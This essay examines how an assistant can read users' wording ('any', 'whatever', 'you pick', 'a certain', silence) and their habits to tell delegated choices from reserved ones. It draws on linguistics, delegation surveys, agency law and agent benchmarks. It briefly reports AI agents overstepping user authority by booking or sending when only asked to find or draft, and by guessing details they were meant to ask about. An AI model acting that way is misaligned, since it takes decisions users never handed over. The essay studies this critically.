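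People don't always agree on which losses are small. Scanlon notes that some people resent even a brief buzzer that reminds them to fasten a seat belt, though he considers that loss of freedom trivial. An assistant can't rely on its own sense of what matters to decide which losses are small, because the user may be one of the people who mind the buzzer. It should be especially slow to call a choice trivial when the user has explicitly asked to make it. If someone writes "let me pick the envelope" and the assistant picks it anyway, the envelope's color still doesn't matter much, but the user has learned that asking to choose doesn't work and will have less reason to trust the assistant with the present.

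## What in a user's wording shows that a choice is handed over or kept back?

Few users are as explicit as the one who writes "let me pick the envelope." More often the clue is a small word. "Book any Italian place near the station" leaves the choice of restaurant to the assistant, while "send me a few Italian places near the station" keeps it with the user. Linguists have studied some of these words for decades, mostly for reasons unrelated to assistants. Any of them can mislead, and often the user hasn't mentioned the choice at all.

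### "Any", "or" and "you pick"

Suppose the birthday user writes, "Order any cake from the bakery on Mill Street." The assistant has to order one cake, and the user has accepted in advance whichever one it orders. Linguists call this the *free-choice* reading of "any." "Or" usually has the same effect, so "order a lemon cake or a chocolate one" lets the assistant choose between the two flavors.

It is surprisingly hard to explain why. In ordinary logic, "A" entails "A or B": if you posted the letter, then it is true that you posted it or burned it. If commands worked the same way, anyone told to post a letter could conclude that they had been told to post it or burn it, and then burn it. This puzzle is known as Ross's paradox. Aloni (2007), in *Free choice, modals, and imperatives*, solves it by treating a command as presenting a set of alternatives. "Lemon or chocolate" presents two, and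 "any cake" presents one for each cake in the shop. The command A₁ or … or Aₙ then expresses

◇A₁ ∧ … ∧ ◇Aₙ ∧ □(A₁ ∨ … ∨ Aₙ)

where ◇ means that the speaker's wishes allow something and □ means that they require it. The speaker wants at least one of the alternatives to happen and would accept each of them. "Post the letter" presents only one alternative, so it gives nobody permission to burn anything.

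A user delegates a choice by permitting each option, which is what the ◇ terms express. In one of Aloni's examples, a grandmother tells a child to take any card, then forbids the ace as the child goes to pick one. The second remark sounds wrong because "any card" had already allowed the ace. Had she said "take a card", she could have excluded the ace without withdrawing a permission. *Modal inferences in marked indefinites* (Aloni and Port, 2011) gives a similar example, in which a speaker says you may bring a friend, then adds that it shouldn't be John. So "order a cake" hands over the choice slightly less firmly than "order any cake", and the assistant should be less surprised if the user later adds a restriction.

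But the rest of a request still applies when the user says "any". In Kadmon and Landman's analysis, which Aloni builds on, "any" widens the range of things a noun covers. Someone who says "I don't have *any* socks" is ruling out wet socks as well as dry ones. "Any cake" similarly includes unusually shaped cakes, but the cake must still be "not too expensive" and safe for the guest with the nut allergy.

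The noun that "any" modifies also matters. "Send me any ideas you have for a present" lets the assistant choose the ideas but leaves the choice of present to the user. "Any" doesn't show how much the user wants the thing done. Francis (2020) points out that "any" can appear both in commands and in weak imperatives, which only express permission or indifference, as in "Eat! Don't eat! I don't care." If the assistant offers to order a cake and the user replies "sure, order any cake you like", the user might be just as happy with no cake.

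More rarely, "or" lists possibilities without offering a choice between them. Aloni repeats an older example in which a teacher tells John to stop his foolishness or leave the room, then forbids him to leave when he gets up. Aloni considers this reading marginal in commands, but users often list possibilities outside commands. A user who writes "I'm getting her a necklace or a weekend away" is describing a decision they are still making.

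"You pick" clearly hands over the choice because it names who decides. "Surprise me" also hands it over, and a user who says it doesn't want the assistant to check the answer with them first. Users who say either phrase may still care about the result. For example, someone who says "surprise me with the wine" may be disappointed by a dull bottle. But a user who says "surprise me with some gift ideas" is asking only for unusual ideas and still chooses the gift.

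### Two meanings of "whatever"

Compare two instructions about the cake:

> Order whatever cake looks good.

> Order whatever cake she had last year.

The first delegates the choice. The second has one right answer, which the user has forgotten or never knew, so the assistant should look for it in last year's messages. Linguists call these the *indifference* and *ignorance* readings. Veneeta Dayal described the ignorance reading in 1997, and von Fintel (2000) added the indifference reading in *Whatever*. In class notes from the year before, also titled *Whatever*, von Fintel and Heim (1999) illustrate indifference with John, who grabs whatever tool is handy and bangs a nail back in. John can see what he is holding, but another tool would have done. For ignorance they use "Whatever Mary is cooking uses onions", where the speaker can't name the dish.

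An assistant can tell a delegated choice from a reserved one by asking whether another answer would have served equally well. Chocolate is as good as lemon if the user asks for "whatever cake looks good", but it is a mistake if the user asks for "whatever cake we had last year" and that cake was lemon. *Whatever* (Condoravdi, 2008) treats both readings of the word as special cases of free choice, which may be why the assistant has to look at what follows "whatever" to tell them apart.

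The words after "whatever" sometimes name someone else to make the choice. In "Book whatever restaurant my sister suggests," the user leaves the choice of restaurant to the sister, so the assistant's own preference is irrelevant.

A user can also say "whatever" about something they have already settled. Abenina-Adar (2019), in *Know whether and -ever free relative clauses*, argues that the word requires only that the answer isn't common knowledge between the speaker and the listener. A cook who knows what is in the pot can tease a guest by saying that there is a lot of garlic in "whatever I am cooking". Two people who disagree about whether Bill is baking a cherry pie or a rhubarb pie can still agree that there is a lot of sugar in whatever pie he is baking, because the kind of pie doesn't matter to the claim about sugar. Similarly, "Leave $150 in the budget for whatever I'm giving her" treats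 the present as irrelevant only to the budget. The user may have bought it last week or may still be deciding. Either way, the user hasn't asked the assistant to choose it.

### Ideas, shortlists and verbs that commit

A user who asks for "ideas", "options" or "a shortlist" is usually reserving the final choice, as with the gift. For example, a user who says "arrange dinner somewhere Italian" delegates the choice of restaurant, but could reserve it by saying "send me a shortlist of Italian places" instead.

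A user who asks for ideas usually keeps the final choice but delegates the shortlist. An assistant that cuts forty restaurants to three has rejected thirty-seven that the user will probably never hear about. A good shortlist therefore includes options that differ in ways the user might care about, such as one quiet place and one lively one, instead of three versions of the assistant's favorite. The main exception to reading "ideas" as a reservation is a user who also hands over the final choice, as in "Give me some ideas, or just go with the best one if I haven't replied by Friday."

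Verbs differ in a similar way. "Find", "compare", "look into" and "draft" leave the user with information or a document they can ignore. "Book", "buy", "send" and "cancel" change something that other people will rely on. An assistant that books a flight when told to find one has overhelped, in Falcone and Castelfranchi's sense. Some benchmarks now use pairs of requests that differ only in what the user asked for.

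Software designers already distinguish tools that only read information from tools that can change it. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for customer-service agents in which the component that checks facts has only read-only tools, so it can look up a flight reservation but can't change it. As a first approximation, the verbs in a user's request can be sorted the same way, since "compare" needs only tools that read and "book" needs one that writes.

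But people don't choose verbs with this much care. A user who types "Find us a table for the 14th" between meetings probably wants a table booked by the end of the day. "Get", "sort out" and "arrange" can mean either the search or the whole job. Verbs that tell the assistant to complete an action can mislead too. The students in the OpenClaw study had asked for an email to be drafted *and sent*, but still wished they had seen it first. A user who says "Send my mother a card" has authorized the assistant to send it, but not obviously to write the message inside.

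### Blanks, "for now" and "a certain"

A user who says "Put it down as seven for now" gives the assistant a provisional answer, which it can use but shouldn't rely on heavily. The assistant can ask the restaurant for a table at seven, but it shouldn't have that time printed on twelve invitations, because the user has said it may change. A user who says "To be decided" reserves the choice without giving even a provisional answer. People can forget to come back to either kind of choice. If the restaurant releases unconfirmed tables on the 10th, the assistant should bring the time up on the 8th instead of treating the user's silence as a final answer.

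Blanks are harder to read. Suppose the user drafts an invitation with three of them:

> Join us at [restaurant] for Mum's 70th. Love from [names]. PS: [something about Dad]

The assistant can fill the first blank once it has booked. The second needs a fact, which it can look up or ask for. The third is almost certainly one the user means to write personally, and they would not like to find that the assistant had written about Dad for them. All three have the same brackets, so the assistant has to work out who could supply the missing words in each. A user who sends a blank template and says "fill this in" has delegated more, though perhaps still not the part about Dad.

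"A certain" usually means the user has already made the choice. If the user writes "there's a certain song I want when the cake comes in", they have a preference they haven't stated, and the assistant should ask which song it is. The linguist von Heusinger describes the common intuition that a speaker using such a phrase intends to refer to a particular thing they have in mind, though linguists have no agreed definition. *Something About Anything* explains "certain" and "any" by asking whether the speaker would be satisfied if we replaced the phrase with something selected by the speaker's own preferences. They would be for "a certain song" but not for "any song", because a user who says that any song will do means more than that their favorite will do.

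"Some" can be confusing because it can also refer to one particular thing, as in "some restaurant my sister mentioned", but here the user can't name the restaurant. Von Fintel and Heim note that "some" and "a certain" differ in what they signal about the speaker's knowledge, and quote the philosopher Peter Strawson, who thought that "some" acknowledges that a fuller identification might be wanted. The assistant should ask the user about the certain song and the sister about the restaurant. "A certain" also has a vaguer use, as in "somewhere with a certain charm", where the user may be unable to be more exact.

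### When the user hasn't mentioned it

The birthday request contains nothing about where the table should be. An assistant might reason as follows:

1. The user wants the dinner to go well and knows that the assistant will act on this message.
2. Adding "not next to the door" would have taken five seconds.
3. A user who cared about the table's position would therefore have mentioned it.
4. They didn't mention it, so they don't care, and the assistant can choose.

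The reasoning follows the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that listeners expect speakers to be as informative as the conversation requires. It is often correct, and delegation would be impractical if users had to list everything they didn't care about. But step 3 fails in at least three common situations.

A user may not mention a choice because they haven't made it yet. Someone who is still deciding whether to give a speech has no preference to report, even if they care a lot about the decision. They aren't being uncooperative by leaving it out, and their silence doesn't give the assistant permission to tell the restaurant that there will be a speech at nine.

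The user may also have forgotten, as they did with the nut allergy. People can mention only what occurs to them, so silence is informative mainly about questions that somebody has raised. Abenina-Adar discusses a more precise finding by the linguist Jan van Kuppevelt. If someone asks how many patients a doctor treated, "five" means exactly five. But suppose every doctor who treated at least five patients gets an ice cream sandwich, and someone asks whether this doctor will get one. "Yes, she treated five patients" is now compatible with her having treated eight, because nobody needed the exact number. If the assistant asks "Is there anything the kitchen should know?" and the user answers "just that it's a birthday", that is fair evidence that they know of no allergies, while their original message was no evidence either way.

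The third failure is that silence can mean the user reserves a choice. People leave out things that seem too obvious to mention, and those can be the things they care about most. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) built 205 test scenarios around such unstated requirements, using actions available on an iPhone. A user who says "delete old documents to free up space" hasn't mentioned active projects or files without a backup, but obviously wants to keep them. The best of the 16 models tested, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the unstated requirements in 48.3% of scenarios. The researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so the figure applies to deliberately hard cases for an earlier generation of models. Still, it suggests that treating silence as permission has been a practical weakness in AI agents.

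Silence is therefore the best evidence of delegation when a detail is minor, the user has recently had reason to think about it, and no ordinary person would assume a particular answer. The table's position probably meets these conditions, but step-free access to the restaurant doesn't if the mother uses a wheelchair.

### Writing for a colleague and writing for an AI

Users also leave out different things depending on who they think is reading. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals at one institution to choose a project that would take months and describe it in two documents, one for a new human colleague and one for a competent AI. Participants had 20 minutes per document, and the order varied. The documents for the AI averaged 346 words, and those for the colleague averaged 175.

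Petridis and colleagues compare instructions written for a person to a compass and those written for an AI to railway tracks. Participants gave human colleagues a goal and some possible directions. For the AI, all 16 participants prescribed the outputs they wanted, and many listed the sources to use or the points at which it had to stop and check in. One participant, who was planning a home renovation, named the planning department as a source for the AI but not for a person, explaining, "I hired them because they know where to go."

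A user may give a detailed instruction because they have a strong preference or because they don't trust the AI's judgment. One participant feared that an AI told to "use a database" would install something powerful but hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would see that the project needed something simple. If he names a particular database to prevent this, he may care only that it is easy to run. The assistant should still use the one he named, but if it can't, it will do better to look for an equally simple database than a technically similar one.

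Omissions are also harder to interpret. One participant told the AI to "feel free to explore as broadly and widely as you see fit" between daily check-ins. Petridis and colleagues found no such permission in the documents written for human colleagues, because participants assumed that a colleague already had that freedom. A colleague can therefore often treat an omission as room for judgment, but an AI that does the same may be taking freedom that the user thought they had to grant explicitly.

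A long document doesn't mean that the user has decided everything. Some participants wrote open questions into their documents, such as "Should this be a mobile application?", and one observed that people often start without a clear picture of what they want. Another noticed that her list of instructions for the AI had taken on "some sort of like, finality", and added points where the AI had to get her approval. Many users won't notice that their draft looks more settled than they are.

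The participants were experienced AI users in technical jobs. They were imagining long projects, never ran their instructions, and had in mind models that newer ones have since surpassed. Petridis and colleagues expect people to write looser instructions as they come to trust AI systems more. If that happens, gaps in requests to an AI will become more like gaps in requests to a colleague, but an assistant can't assume that a particular user already writes this way.

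### "I don't mind" and "up to you"

"I don't mind" and "up to you" should be easier to interpret than silence, because the user has at least addressed the question. Taken literally, "I don't mind" is about what the user wants and "up to you" is about who decides, so a user can have a preference and still hand over the choice, as in "I'd love somewhere quiet, but it's up to you."

People also use both phrases to be polite. A guest who would much prefer coffee says "I don't mind" because the host has already made tea. Someone who wants the window seat says "up to you" because asking for it would seem demanding. The listener is supposed to notice, or to offer again. Politeness can also disguise a reserved choice. "Maybe run it past me, if it's not too much trouble" sounds optional, but the user may be quite annoyed if the assistant skips it.

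Users probably do less of this with software. Participants in the study by Petridis and colleagues liked that they could be direct with an AI, and one said the same directness might sound like badgering to a person. So "I don't mind" is likely to be meant more literally when typed to an assistant than when said to a friend, although some people are polite to machines too and the study didn't test this phrase.

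An assistant will often be reading messages that people wrote to each other. If it is planning the dinner from a family group chat and the sister wrote "anywhere's fine by me!", she was being tactful with her sibling and may still have a preference. The subject matters too, since "I don't mind" is more believable about napkins than about who gives the toast. A gentle follow-up such as "Is there anywhere you'd rather avoid?" lets her express a preference without seeming difficult.

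### When "surprise me" leads to a question

An assistant can still ask about a choice that the user has plainly handed over, and one recent design would encourage this. The system that Li and colleagues built decides at each step whether to act, ask the user or look something up. They had good reason to separate asking from looking up. In 19,022 decision steps from simulated retail and airline tasks, 89.1% of the cases concerned information the agent could get from records, policies or arithmetic, and only 10.9% concerned something the user had to supply. With their system, a small model's average success rate on these tasks rose from 17.40% to 28.17%.

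The system samples K guesses about the user's goal, normally five. For each guess k it estimates a probability distribution pₖ over the next action. Writing p̄ for the average of these distributions and H for *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, it computes

AU = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ)

EU = (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ)

AU is high when different guesses about the goal lead to different actions, so the system asks the user if AU is above 0.25. EU is high when the right action is unclear even once the goal is fixed. If AU is not above 0.25 but EU is above 0.20, the system looks something up. If neither is above its threshold, it acts.

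To set these thresholds, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 240 decision steps according to a written rubric and then corrected the labels by hand. When only the user's choice remains open and the user says "I don't care", "whatever is cheaper" or "surprise me", the rubric puts the case in the category where the agent should ask the user. For the study of delegation this is backwards, because all three users have handed the choice over. "Whatever is cheaper" even includes a rule for choosing, so the agent only has to check the prices. Under another line of the rubric, the annotator should choose "no uncertainty" whenever the agent can finish without asking anything else, which would give these cases the opposite label.

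The scheme sorts missing information by where it can be found and has no category for who is entitled to decide. So a user who has handed over a choice ends up in the same category as one who is facing it. The formulas also mishandle delegated choices. Suppose the user says that any table will do, and two are free. Every guess about the goal is then the same and gives each table a probability of ½. AU is 0 and EU is about 0.69 using natural logarithms, so the system looks for more facts, although it needs none. In practice, a model may favor the first table on the list, which would lower EU and let the system act.

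If all five guesses are that the user wants the necklace, and the model is sure that ordering it comes next, both scores are 0 and the system orders it, even if the user meant to choose the present personally. The agents in these tests also follow company policies that can require the user's confirmation, which would catch some cases like this. Phrases like "surprise me" are probably rare when people return shoes or change flights, so the odd labels may have done little harm there. A general assistant should check whether the user has already said who decides before it measures uncertainty about what they want.

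### The cues side by side

| Cue | Usual reading | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| "Any cake", "lemon or chocolate" | Delegated, with every option acceptable | "Any ideas for a present" frees the ideas but not the present |
| "You pick", "surprise me" | Delegated, though the user may care how it turns out | "Surprise me with some ideas" keeps the final choice |
| "Whatever looks good" | Delegated | "Whatever she had last year" has one right answer |
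| "Ideas", "options", "a shortlist" | Reserved | The user adds "or just go with the best one" |
| "Find", "compare", "draft" | The user keeps the final step | A hurried "find us a table" may mean "book one" |
| "Book", "buy", "send" | The assistant may act | The user may still want to see the details or wording first |
| "For now", "to be decided" | Reserved, sometimes with a provisional answer | The user may have forgotten, and a deadline may be close |
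| A blank or placeholder | Reserved, or waiting for a fact | "Fill this in" delegates most blanks |
| "A certain song" | Unsaid preference, so ask which | "A certain charm" is just vague |
| "I don't mind" | No preference | The speaker is being polite or hasn't decided |
| "Up to you" | Delegated | The speaker is being polite and hopes for a second offer |
| No mention at all | Delegated, if the detail is minor | The user is undecided, forgot, or thought it too obvious to say |

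## Which decisions do people usually keep, and which do they hand over?

When a user hasn't said who should decide something, the assistant can make a reasonable guess from what the decision is about. Most people would let an assistant choose their train home but not their baby's name. The assistant should revise its guess in light of anything the user does say. Suppose four in five users are happy to leave the choice of restaurant to the assistant, so the odds of delegation are 4 to 1. Suppose also that users who want to choose are ten times as likely to write "send me a few places" as users who don't. Once a user writes that, the odds fall to 4 to 10, and the assistant should send the list. The initial guess matters most for details the user never mentions, because the assistant has little other evidence about them.

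### What people say they would hand over

The broadest recent evidence comes from *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. The survey covered 45 tasks, five in each of nine areas of life, and each person rated one randomly chosen task from every area. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

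| Area | Average rating | Some of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | Booking flights, finding restaurants |
| Communication | 2.37 | Drafting messages, scheduling appointments |
| Learning | 2.26 | Practicing a language, making flashcards |
| Household | 2.09 | Finding recipes, planning repairs |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | Budgeting, canceling subscriptions |
| Work | 1.96 | Filing expenses, reviewing job applicants |
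| Physical health | 1.95 | Interpreting symptoms, tracking medication |
| Creative work | 1.93 | Writing stories, designing images |
| Mental health | 1.51 | Journaling, coping with stress |

The order is about what most people would expect, but eight of the nine averages fall within half a point of each other, and people disagreed widely within each area. In personal finance, 18.7% of ratings were "none" and 17.0% were "the entire amount." Even in mental health, one rating in ten was for handing over the whole task. So an assistant can infer very little about what a particular user wants from the fact that a task involves money.

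Trust was a much better predictor. After adjusting for the area and many other factors, Wheeler and colleagues found that each extra point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with 0.47 more points of desired automation. Each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling was associated with 0.08 fewer. From the bottom to the top of each scale, desired automation rose by about 1.9 points with trust and fell by about 0.3 with worry about lost fulfillment. These are correlations, so people who badly want to be rid of a task may talk themselves into trusting the AI with it.

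Whether people later hand over a task can depend on which of the two reasons they had for keeping it. Someone who writes their own birthday cards because they expect an AI to do it badly may change their mind after seeing a few good ones, but someone who enjoys writing cards has no reason to stop just because the software has improved.

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers similar questions about 844 tasks from their own occupations. On average, workers favored automation for 46.1% of the tasks, most often to free up time for more valuable work. They were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed, and in arts, design and media the average rating was favorable for only 17.1% of tasks. These answers date from early 2025, when AI agents were much less capable, so workers might trust them with more today.

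### Doing the work without having the last word

People can want an AI to do nearly all the work on a task and still want to make the final decision. Wheeler and colleagues asked everyone who wanted at least some AI involvement how the AI should do the task. In 48.0% of the usable answers, people wanted it to carry out the task itself, and in 66.2% they wanted it to help or work alongside them. About a quarter of the answers included both. One person wanted the AI to find and coordinate appointment times but ask before confirming any. The researchers call this *bounded autonomy*. For the birthday dinner, the assistant might phone restaurants, check the menus and put a table on hold, and the user would confirm the booking.

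Wheeler and colleagues say that people often favored bounded autonomy, but only 8.8% of the answers explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for the user. Some of the other respondents may also want to make the final decision, because the question asked how the AI should do the task and many people may not have thought to mention who should decide. The answers show that some people want bounded autonomy, but we can't tell from them how many.

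Shao and colleagues measured human involvement more directly, on a five-level scale from an AI working alone to one that needs continuous human involvement to function. For 47.5% of tasks, workers preferred more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary. The middle level, an equal partnership, was the most common preference in 47 of the 104 occupations.

The survey asked workers how much collaboration they would *need* to complete the task effectively, so a high answer doesn't necessarily mean they want to stay in charge. A worker who thinks the AI will make mistakes would give a high answer even if they would love to be rid of the task. Someone who expects the AI to do well but wants to decide anyway might give the same answer.

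### What survey answers can't show

People may feel differently about delegation after seeing the result than when answering a survey, where they don't have to live with what the AI does. Communication tasks, which included drafting messages, had the second-highest average in the Wheeler survey. But the small group of students who used OpenClaw trusted it least after it had emailed for them.

Stated wishes also don't match what people use AI for. Shao and colleagues compared their results with records of how people used Claude.ai around the start of 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of the usage. Shao and colleagues think this reflects needs that usage data don't yet capture. Other possible reasons are that some of these occupations are small and that some of the workers like the idea of automation more than they would like using it.

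A more basic problem is that both surveys asked about whole tasks, and a task usually contains many choices. A user who would hand over all of "finding restaurants" might still want to decide whether to invite an estranged uncle to the dinner. An assistant can't infer that preference from an average for travel or communication.

### Sorting decisions by their features

An assistant could instead look at the features of each decision. Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are We Recommending To?*, propose a *delegation spectrum* based on three of them. Delegation works best, they argue, when people can spell out their preferences in advance, when software can check whether the result is good, and when the stakes are low or the decision is easy to reverse. They illustrate the spectrum with examples, including these five:

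| Decision | Can the user spell out preferences? | Can software check the result? | Stakes | Suggested delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the usual printer paper | High | High | Low | Full |
| Pick a family health-insurance plan | Medium | Medium | High | Medium to high |
| Find a gift for a sister's birthday | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Choose what to watch tonight | Low | Low | Low | Low |
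| Choose a dress for a summer wedding | Low | Low | Low | Minimal |

The researchers based these ratings on their own judgment and didn't test them on users, but most seem sensible. They rightly leave the birthday gift to the human. Stakes seem to matter less than the other two features, because the researchers would delegate more of the insurance decision than the film decision, even though the insurance plan has the highest stakes of the five and the film has some of the lowest.

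The film and the dress have identical ratings, yet the researchers would delegate even less of the choice of dress than of the choice of film, so something other than the three features must explain the difference. The explanation may be what Scanlon calls demonstrative value, because the other guests will take the dress as a sign of the wearer's taste, while nobody needs to know about the film.

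The spectrum is also mainly about what an agent could do well, which can differ from what the user wants to hand over. The birthday user was glad to hand over the choice of restaurant, although that choice would score poorly on the first two features.

### Why people hand over decisions that matter

An assistant would badly misread many users if it assumed they reserve a decision whenever the stakes are high. Bartling and colleagues did find that people paid more to keep control of a decision when more money depended on it. But when Wheeler and colleagues asked how much each task affected people's long-term well-being or identity, the answers didn't predict how much automation people wanted once the model included trust and the other factors. High stakes might still matter indirectly, by making people trust the AI less.

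People may hand over a decision for reasons that have little to do with its importance. Choosing takes effort, and someone else may know more. Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025) add that people who are confident in their own choice have reason to insist on making it, while people who think others are better informed may let those others decide. These reasons can apply to large decisions too. For example, a patient may let a surgeon choose the technique because a mistake would be so serious.

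People may also want to avoid being the one who made the wrong choice. Beattie, Baron, Hershey and Spranca (1994) studied *decision aversion*, a preference for not having to make a decision even when making it would lead to the same outcomes. They traced it partly to anticipated regret and fear of blame. In *Delegating Decisions*, Steffel and Williams (2018) tested whether such worries lead people to delegate their choices.

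In one experiment, 366 students could choose a free set of earphones or let the experimenter choose for them. When the options were silver earbuds and black over-the-head headphones, 11% let the experimenter choose. When the options were silver and gray earbuds, which students found harder to choose between, 28% did. In another experiment, people imagined that they had a serious neck injury and had to decide whether to have surgery. About 20% left the decision to the doctor when they read about the options in plain language, and 38% did when they read about them in medical jargon.

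People sometimes delegated a choice even when the other person knew no more than they did. Steffel and Williams asked 403 people to imagine choosing between two foreign films with a friend who offered to help. When the friend had seen neither film, 30% delegated an easy choice and 54% delegated a hard one. The friend couldn't offer much insight but could share the responsibility. In a separate study, people imagined ending up with an ice cream they disliked. They rated their own responsibility at 5.9 out of 7 if they had picked the flavor and 4.5 if the server had.

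Steffel and Williams also tested importance separately from difficulty. They asked 815 people to imagine choosing a new doctor. Some would be tied to their choice for a year, and others could switch whenever they liked. Making the choice harder raised delegation from 29% to 44%, but making it binding made no reliable difference. However, people rated the binding choice only slightly more important than the other, at 4.9 against 4.6 on a seven-point scale, so the experiment doesn't show whether a large difference in stakes would affect delegation.

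People may be more inclined to hand over a decision when they are choosing for someone else. Steffel and two colleagues found that people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when they were making it for another person (Northeastern University, *New research explores why people 'pass the buck'*). Finding a care home for a parent often means choosing among unattractive options for someone the user loves. Many users would never let anyone else decide. Others would badly want someone to tell them what to do, and might want it more the more the decision matters. High stakes therefore make a wrong guess about who should decide more harmful, but an assistant can't infer from them whether the user wants to make the choice.

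Someone desperate to avoid a decision may still not want the assistant to make it. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit use the term *second-order decision* for a choice about how to handle decisions. Delegating is one such choice, but people can also follow a rule or take a small step that they can later undo. The user choosing a care home might be relieved to hear that one home offers a two-week trial stay. An assistant that took their distress as a request to choose would overlook this option.

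It is also unclear whether an assistant can take the blame as a person can. Steffel and Williams's participants delegated to doctors, friends and experimenters. If an AI picks a bad care home, the user's sister may well blame the user for having asked an AI.

Jang and Urminsky (2020) found in *Entrusting Future to Others’ Hands* that people were more willing to leave a choice to chance, an algorithm or another person when the outcome lay in the future. A user who hands over the seating plan two months before a dinner may therefore care about it a great deal the day before. An assistant given a decision early should probably expect some users to want it back.

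### Where the law draws the line

In American law, an agent usually has authority to do what the principal expressly asked for and whatever is necessary or incidental to it, as the agent reasonably understands the principal's wishes. The second part, a form of *implied authority*, covers what the instructions leave unsaid. Someone hired to rent out a flat can normally advertise it and show people around without asking the owner about each visit. By analogy, an assistant arranging a dinner could phone the restaurant, give the user's name, and perhaps pay a small deposit. It would be much harder to argue that arranging a dinner includes signing a contract that commits the user to spending $3,000.

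The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law from 2006 that many American states have adopted, requires express permission for some acts. Under section 201, unless the document specifically grants the power, an agent can't make gifts, create or change a trust, change who will receive the principal's life insurance or retirement savings, or pass the agent's own authority to someone else. A general grant of authority to do everything the principal could do isn't specific enough.

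Whether an agent needs an express grant of authority depends on more than the amount of money involved. Under the Act, a general grant can let an agent sell the principal's house at a fair price, but changing the beneficiary of a small life insurance policy still requires an express grant. The principal gets the money from the house sale, whereas a gift or a change of beneficiary usually brings the principal nothing in return and determines who will benefit from the principal's property. According to the official commentary, the rule exists because gifts and changes of beneficiary pose a risk to the principal's property and estate plan.

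An assistant could use the same idea. Paying a normal price for something the user asked for is usually part of the job, but the assistant should be slower to assume it may give the user's money away or decide which relatives benefit. This gives the right answer for the necklace, though for a different reason from Scanlon's. The drafters were worried about agents misusing property, often when its owners could no longer supervise them. Their list also leaves out many things users may want to decide themselves, such as what a birthday card says about their late father.

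### What a habit shows

An assistant that has worked with someone for years can look at what that person has done before instead of relying on averages or legal defaults. In *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents use such a record. They built a simulated iPhone with 26 apps, filled it with 3,051 past events from the life of an invented user, and wrote 130 requests with missing details. Each missing detail was either *inferable*, meaning the agent could work it out from the history, or *ask-only*, meaning only the user could supply it. If the user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", past reservations show which restaurant they mean but not how many people are coming this time.

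Even when an agent can infer a detail, the user's most frequent past choice isn't always the right one. In one of the researchers' examples, most of the user's past flights were in window seats, but the user has always chosen the aisle in recent months, so the agent should book an aisle seat. In another, someone who normally takes the cheapest ride asks for a premium one for a special trip.

The agents were much better at carrying out actions than at fitting them to the user. Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven models that Ning and colleagues tested, completed 91.6% of the required actions but got everything right for the user in only 47.7% of the tasks. It asked for fewer than half of the details it could learn only by asking.

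Giving agents more history helped them infer preferences but didn't help them notice which details they still needed to ask about. For a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, the score on details that could be inferred from history rose from 35% with no history to 63% with the 50 most relevant events. But as it received more history, the share of details it asked about, among those it could learn only by asking, fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. In its reasoning, it often considered asking the user but then justified a guess instead. A long record can evidently make an agent too confident about things the record doesn't cover.

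The benchmark counts a question about an inferable detail as unnecessary. This is fair when the user asks for "my usual restaurant", because those words tell the agent to follow the habit. It is less clear when the user doesn't mention the habit. Suppose a user has sent their mother tulips for her last six birthdays, and this year writes only "I need to sort out something for Mum." An assistant could confidently predict tulips. Whether it may order them depends on how the habit came about:

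- The user may have decided years ago that Mum gets tulips, so as not to have to think about it every year. This is a second-order decision, and an assistant that orders tulips is carrying it out.
- The user may have spent an evening each year looking at presents and settled on tulips every time. Ordering them now would take away a choice that the user has always made personally.
- The user may have taken whatever the florist had on the front page. They would probably be just as happy with roses.
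- The mother may have lived abroad, where only one florist delivered. If she has since moved nearby, the user might want to give her something quite different.

All four users have the same six receipts. Their browsing might help to tell them apart, since someone who looks at forty other presents before buying tulips is probably not following a routine. But the receipts alone mostly show what a user would accept if the assistant were choosing, and are much weaker evidence that the user has delegated the choice.

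A record of past *delegation* is more useful. If the assistant chose the flowers in each of the last two years and the user thanked it both times, the assistant has some reason to think it may choose them again. If the user rewrote every card message the assistant drafted, it should expect the user to want to write this one too. The law makes a similar distinction. A principal who repeatedly lets an agent do something can give the agent reason to believe it has authority to do it again. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, by contrast, the principal's history of making gifts can guide an agent who already has the power to make them, but doesn't create that power.

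The difference between predicting a choice and having permission to make it hardly matters for printer paper, because few people care about choosing it themselves and reordering the usual brand is nearly always what they want. The difference matters far more when people want to make the choice themselves or when their circumstances have changed since they last made it.

### Highly personal decisions

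In *advance care planning*, people record their wishes about very personal medical decisions, such as whether doctors should try to restart their heart, in case they later become unable to decide. Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, asked 15 people aged 40 or over in Singapore to train an AI to make these decisions for them. Each person told the AI about their values and then went through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. They first decided whether they would want resuscitation, and then saw what the AI recommended and why.

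Participants said they agreed with the AI in 65 of the 75 cases (86.7%), but this overstates how well it predicted their decisions. The AI matched their original decision in only 56 cases (about 75%). In the other nine, it recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen, and the person then endorsed its recommendation. The AI's reasons may have helped these people see what they really wanted, or they may have given way to a confident explanation. We can't tell which from this study. One participant complained that the AI was too agreeable and should have challenged them more.

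People disagreed about how much authority the AI should have. Some wanted only a tool to help them put their values into words, while others wanted a proxy that could decide for them, with or without human approval. A woman who had seen heart failure and chronic lung disease in other people said she would trust the AI over a doctor, because she thought the law would require the doctor to attempt resuscitation. A man who agreed with the AI in four of the five scenarios still said the decision was too painful for a bot to make.

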